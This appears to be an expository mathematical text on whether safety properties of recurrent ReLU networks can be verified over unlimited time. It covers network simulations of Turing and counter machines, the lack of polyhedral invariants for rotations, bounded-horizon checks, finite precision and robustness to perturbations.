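The proof that safety over unlimited time is undecidable uses a recurrent network that imitates a computer. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose a network can imitate any program and sets one of its units to 1 exactly when the program stops. A verifier that could always decide whether this unit stays below 1 would solve the halting problem.

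The obstacle is that a program may need unlimited memory, while the network has a fixed number of units. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag got around this in 1995 by storing a stack of bits in one number. A stack is a list that a program can change only at the top, by adding a bit ("pushing") or removing one ("popping").

Let q be the number, with q = 0 for the empty stack. The operations are:

- Pushing the bit b replaces q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
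- The top bit is 4q − 2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
- Popping the top bit b replaces q with 4q − 2b − 1.

For example, pushing 1 onto the empty stack gives q = 0.75. Pushing 0 next gives 0.75/4 + 0.25 = 0.4375. To read the top bit, the network computes 4 × 0.4375 − 2 = −0.25, which clips to 0. Popping that bit gives 1.75 − 0 − 1 = 0.75, the value before 0 was pushed. The top bit is now 3 − 2 = 1, and popping it gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, which represents the empty stack.

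A network of continuous functions can't jump from 0 to 1, but this encoding doesn't require it to. If the top bit is 0, q lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and if it is 1, q lies between 0.75 and 1. The clipped line rises from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.75, where q never lies.

Clipping a value z to the range from 0 to 1 takes two ReLUs, as in ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). The network also has to apply an operation only when the program requires it. If s is 0 or 1 and v lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(v + s − 1) equals v when s = 1 and equals 0 when s = 0, so s switches v on or off without a multiplication.

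Two stacks are enough to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, and the other holds the tape to the right. Moving the head means popping a bit from one stack and pushing it onto the other.

### Counters in a ReLU network

Heikki Hyötyniemi later described a network of ordinary ReLU units that, according to Schilling and Zimmermann, imitates a two-counter machine. Such a machine stores two whole numbers, called counters, and its program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is 0, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. These instructions are enough to imitate any program, though very slowly.

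The version by Schilling and Zimmermann carries only three numbers from one step to the next: the current line p and the two counters. One way to write the instructions with ReLUs starts with a signal for each line ℓ:

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

This is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 when p is any other whole number. If line ℓ adds 1 to the counter c, the update is c′ = c + a, and if it subtracts 1, the update is c′ = ReLU(c − a). In both cases p′ = p + a moves on to the next line. If line ℓ jumps to line m when c is 0, the network computes j = ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only if line ℓ is active and c is 0. It then sets

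p′ = p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·j

which is m if the program jumps and ℓ + 1 if it doesn't. The network adds up the changes from all the lines, and only the active line contributes one. The property "p never reaches the final line" is then true exactly when the program never stops.

This network has one starting state and no inputs, so the undecidability doesn't come from an infinite set of inputs. It doesn't require a large hidden state either, although a longer program needs more ReLUs within each step. Some of these queries encode famous open problems. A two-counter program can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and proving that the corresponding network never reaches the program's final line would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

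Hosseini and colleagues state the result for controllers with memory. In their proof, the environment returns the controller's last action as its next observation, and they ask whether one coordinate of the action ever exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. They also point out an error in an earlier proof for controllers without memory, which built a function with a jump out of ReLUs. This is impossible because ReLUs are continuous, and combining them in this way always gives a continuous function. The counter construction avoids the problem because its signals only have to be correct at whole numbers.

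Newer architectures have the same limit. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) find that it is undecidable in general whether a state-space model accepts at least one input sequence.

### Why some true properties have no invariant

If a property of a ReLU network is false, a tool can eventually find a violation by checking horizons 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a polyhedral invariant with rational coefficients proves the property, a tool can eventually find such an invariant by listing all such polyhedra and checking each one.

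Some ReLU network has a true property that no such invariant proves. If every true property had such an invariant, a tool could alternate between the two searches, and one of them would always finish. This would decide whether any given property holds, which is impossible. The same argument applies to finite unions of polyhedra, to ellipsoids, and to any other family of sets that a program can list and check.

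It doesn't produce an example, but a simple one exists. Take a state (x, y) in the plane that starts at (1, 0) and follows

x′ = 0.6x − 0.8y

y′ = 0.8x + 0.6y

Each step rotates the state by about 53.13 degrees around the origin, so the state stays on the unit circle. On that circle, |x| + |y| is at most √2 ≈ 1.414, so the property that it never exceeds 1.5 is true.

No number of these turns adds up to a whole number of full turns, so the state never returns to (1, 0). After n steps the state is (a/5ⁿ, b/5ⁿ) for some whole numbers a and b. The first step gives a = 3 and b = 4, and each further step replaces a with 3a − 4b and b with 4a + 3b. If a leaves remainder 3 and b leaves remainder 4 on division by 5, so do their replacements. For example, the second step gives a = −7 and b = 24. Therefore b is never 0, as it would have to be at (1, 0).

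Suppose a convex polygon contains the starting point and no step from inside it leads out. Then the turned copy of the polygon lies inside the original, and it has the same area because turning preserves area. It must fill the original, since any missing point would leave a gap with positive area. The turn therefore maps the polygon onto itself and moves each corner to another corner. A polygon has finitely many corners, so each one eventually returns to where it started. But then some number of steps would add up to a whole number of full turns, which we have just ruled out.

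An unbounded polygon wouldn't help, because it would contain points that violate the property. Several polygons together wouldn't help either. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar rotation as an example, where the rotation's only invariant made of finitely many polyhedra is the whole plane. This holds if the invariant must include its boundary.

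A ReLU network can carry out the same rotation with four hidden units, which store the positive and negative parts of x and y separately. With x = p₁ − n₁ and y = p₂ − n₂, the update is

p₁′ = ReLU(0.6x − 0.8y), n₁′ = ReLU(−0.6x + 0.8y)

p₂′ = ReLU(0.8x + 0.6y), n₂′ = ReLU(−0.8x − 0.6y)

The initial state is p₁ = 1 with the other units at 0, and the property is that the sum of the four units never exceeds 1.5.

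Suppose a polyhedron in the four-dimensional state space proved this. We can discard its states with negative units, since no step produces them. The remaining states are bounded, because their four coordinates are nonnegative and add up to at most 1.5. Mapping each of these states to (p₁ − n₁, p₂ − n₂) gives a bounded polygon in the plane. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, each step of the network rotates the corresponding point by 53.13 degrees. The polygon would therefore be an invariant of the rotation, but no such polygon exists.

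For the plane rotation, the disc of radius 1 proves the property immediately, so the only difficulty here is the shape of the set. That difficulty also disappears if each turn shrinks the state slightly. With a factor of 0.9, a regular heptagon with one corner at (1, 0) is an invariant, because it contains the disc of radius 0.9 around the origin and every step from the heptagon lands in that disc. With a factor of 0.999, the same argument needs a regular polygon with 71 sides. As the factor approaches 1, the number of sides an invariant needs grows without limit.

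### Deciding whether a polyhedral invariant exists

A tool that could recognize networks like this one could at least stop searching for a polyhedral invariant. For programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an invariant exists. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, proves this by turning any two-counter machine into a program that has a polyhedral invariant exactly when the machine halts.

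The new program runs the machine and keeps two extra numbers, the step count t and the sum y = 1 + 2 + … + t. After each step of the machine, it copies these into t′ and y′, then repeatedly subtracts t′ from y′ and 1 from t′ until t′ reaches 0. For example, the pair (4, 10) becomes (3, 6), (2, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The program would enter a bad state if y′ were negative when t′ reached 0, but this never happens.

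If the machine stops, the program visits only finitely many states, and Monniaux constructs bounded polyhedra that contain them and exclude the bad state. These polyhedra also contain mixtures of real states, but the mixtures are harmless because the program starts the machine's next step only when y′ is exactly 0. The real pairs (t, y) lie on a parabola and any mixture of different pairs lies above it, so rewinding a mixture leaves y′ above 0.

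If the machine runs forever, the program visits infinitely many points on the parabola. A polyhedron has finitely many faces, so one that contains all these points must also contain a ray along which t′ keeps growing. The parabola eventually rises above any such ray, so the polyhedron contains points below the parabola. Rewinding from one of these points leads to the bad state. For instance, rewinding from (4, 9) gives (3, 5), (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, −1).

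The program is safe in both cases, so even someone who knew that the property was true couldn't always determine whether a polyhedron proves it.

This question had been open for years. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (Monniaux, 2017) proved a weaker version in which the program could test a quadratic condition. *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (Monniaux, 2022) reported failed attempts to remove that condition and mentioned that colleagues had begun to call the question the "Monniaux problem". The rewinding step replaces the quadratic test.

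The theorem covers deterministic programs with six integer or rational variables, and Monniaux leaves the cases of two to five variables open. It doesn't directly cover ReLU networks, because a program's tests can block steps from certain states, while a network takes a step from every state, including every mixture of states inside a polyhedron. A proof for networks would have to control what happens to those mixtures.

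Limiting the number of faces makes the question decidable. For states made of real numbers, Monniaux's 2017 paper shows that the conditions for an invariant with at most k faces can be written as a statement using addition, multiplication and order, which Tarski's algorithm can decide. The algorithm is far too slow for large problems. A tool could try increasing values of k, but the search would never end if no number of faces is enough.

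Fixing the directions of the faces makes the problem easier again. Gawlitza and Monniaux prove that deciding whether some such invariant proves a property is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This class covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Here the choice is where to position the faces, and the cases are the allowed steps, none of which may lead outside the faces. The strategy-iteration algorithm solves the problem in exponential time with a moderate amount of memory.

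The problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a program with one variable and one face, so the difficulty comes from the number of pieces in a step, not the number of faces. Gawlitza and Monniaux prove this for general formulas, which can describe jumps that a ReLU step can't make, so the problem could be somewhat easier for networks.

### Limiting the number of steps

A common reply to these results is that real systems run for a limited time. Hosseini and colleagues prove that properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable for piecewise-linear systems. If one step needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)m variables, and a mixed-integer solver can settle the resulting problem. This holds even for the network that simulates a computer, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

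The solver's time can still grow exponentially, as it did with unrolling. The measured difficulty also depends on how the horizon is written. For state-space models, Alsmann and Lange show that finding a bad input sequence of limited length is NP-complete if the length is written in unary, where a length of ten takes ten symbols, and PSPACE-hard if it is written in binary. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time, and researchers generally believe it is larger than NP. The binary version is harder because each extra digit doubles the number of steps.

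### Removing the activations

State-space models use a linear recurrence, and purely linear networks are easier to verify if the same matrix applies at every step and there are no inputs. For such networks, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether an invariant can separate the starting state from a given target state, where the invariant must be a finite union of polyhedra that includes its boundary. The algorithm takes polynomial time for a fixed number of units. On the 53.13-degree rotation, it would correctly report that no such invariant exists.

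The problem becomes undecidable again if the input can choose between two matrices at each step. The proof uses 27 units for sets that include their boundaries and 336 for sets that may not include them. Fijalkow and colleagues didn't try to make these numbers small.

Inputs can cause difficulty even when the network only adds them to the state. Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, consider the update h′ = Ah + x, where x can be any point in a bounded polyhedron. They show that deciding whether one given state can lead to another is at least as hard as the Positivity Problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier terms ever becomes negative, and whether it is decidable has been an open question since the 1970s.

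The positive result is that an algorithm can decide whether the state can reach a given polyhedron, provided the network starts at 0 and can receive small inputs in every direction. The matrix must also shrink states in the long run, and some power of it must have only real eigenvalues. A 45-degree turn with a factor of 0.9 qualifies, since four turns reverse the state and shrink it. The 53.13-degree turn with the same factor doesn't, because no number of these turns brings a direction back to its original line.

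The hard cases are targets on the edge of the reachable set. One such target is 6 for the halving neuron without its ReLU, whose state approaches 6 but never reaches it. It is easier to show that the state can't reach 6.1, because the interval from −6 to 6 is an invariant. With more units, the edge can have infinitely many corners, and the algorithm must determine exactly which side of it the target is on.

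### Finite precision

The undecidability proofs assume numbers with unlimited precision or size, which real computers don't have. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits. The stack encoding uses two of these digits per bit, so the stack can hold only about 26 bits.

If each of n hidden units is stored in b bits, the network has at most 2ⁿᵇ hidden states. The set of states it reaches is therefore finite, and this set is an inductive invariant, so a computer could in principle write down a proof of every true property. Property-directed search always terminates on circuits, and it would also terminate here because rounded arithmetic can be expressed as a circuit.

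A recurrent network usually has far too many states to list. Four 8-bit units have about 4.3 billion states, which a computer can check one by one, but eight have about 18 quintillion, and 64 units of 32 bits have more than 10⁶¹⁶.

A verifier doesn't have to store all these states. For a network without inputs, it can run the network and keep only the current state and a step counter. Once the counter reaches the total number of states, the network must have repeated one and can't reach any new ones. With 64 units of 32 bits, both the state and the counter fit in a few hundred bytes, but the run could take 10⁶¹⁶ steps.

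Inputs complicate the search but don't change this general picture. Alsmann and Lange show that, for state-space models with fixed-width arithmetic, finding a bad input sequence is either PSPACE-complete or in the larger class EXPSPACE, depending on how one writes the number of bits. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory.

A proof of this kind also applies to only one version of the arithmetic. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the tool would have to verify the network again or include a margin for the difference.

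### Small perturbations

Some properties hold only if nothing disturbs the network. For the 53.13-degree rotation, suppose a disturbance can move the state by up to 0.001 after each step. If it always pushes outward by the full amount, the state is more than 1.06 from the origin after 61 steps. Soon afterwards the rotation brings the state close to a diagonal, where |x| + |y| exceeds 1.5. A smaller disturbance has the same effect but takes longer.

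A property that survives some fixed amount of disturbance is much easier to prove, at least if the state stays in a bounded box. A verifier can cut the box into small cells and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell where a step from it can land. It then collects every cell reachable by arrows from the starting state. These cells form an invariant, because any step from one of them stays within them. If none of them contains a bad state, the property holds however long the network runs.

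Following the arrows is like running the network with a small error at each step, because the path may enter a cell at one point and leave it from another. If one step increases distances by at most a factor L, cells of diameter δ add an error of at most (L + 1)δ per step. The check succeeds if the property still holds under errors of that size. Nobody has to choose the right cell size in advance, because the verifier can keep making the cells smaller until it finds a proof.

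Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, formalizes this idea for systems without inputs. A perturbed run may miss the correct next state by less than ε at every step. A system is robust if, whenever perturbed runs from one point can get within ε of a second point for every positive ε, an exact run from the first point can reach the second. For robust systems, it is decidable whether one point leads to another.

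This definition is strict because it has to hold for every pair of points. Under the update h′ = 0.5h, a state that starts at 1 gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it, so even this simple contracting system isn't robust. For a safety check, only the answer to that one question has to stay the same under a small disturbance.

Blanc also describes earlier results on how much memory the problem requires. The problem is in PSPACE under these conditions:

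- The states form a closed box with rational limits.
- A computer can calculate each step to any chosen precision in polynomial time.
- Around each state, one step increases distances by at most some fixed factor.
- The system stays robust to a perturbation of 2^(−q(n)), where n is the number of digits needed to describe the two points and q is some polynomial.

A tanh network with rational weights and a fixed rational input meets the first three conditions, since its hidden state lies between −1 and 1. So requiring answers to hold under a small perturbation can make a problem over unlimited time decidable. This can be true even for networks with several layers of tanh units, for which checking a single step exactly might be undecidable.

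The amount of computation remains a serious obstacle. Using only ten intervals for each of 64 units divides the box into 10⁶⁴ cells. A cleverer algorithm can avoid storing them all, but Blanc proves that the problem for robust systems is PSPACE-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every case. The hard cases in that proof are general dynamical systems, and recurrent networks might be easier. Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel, in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, note that noise stops many systems from simulating a computer, the ability that made the original problem undecidable.
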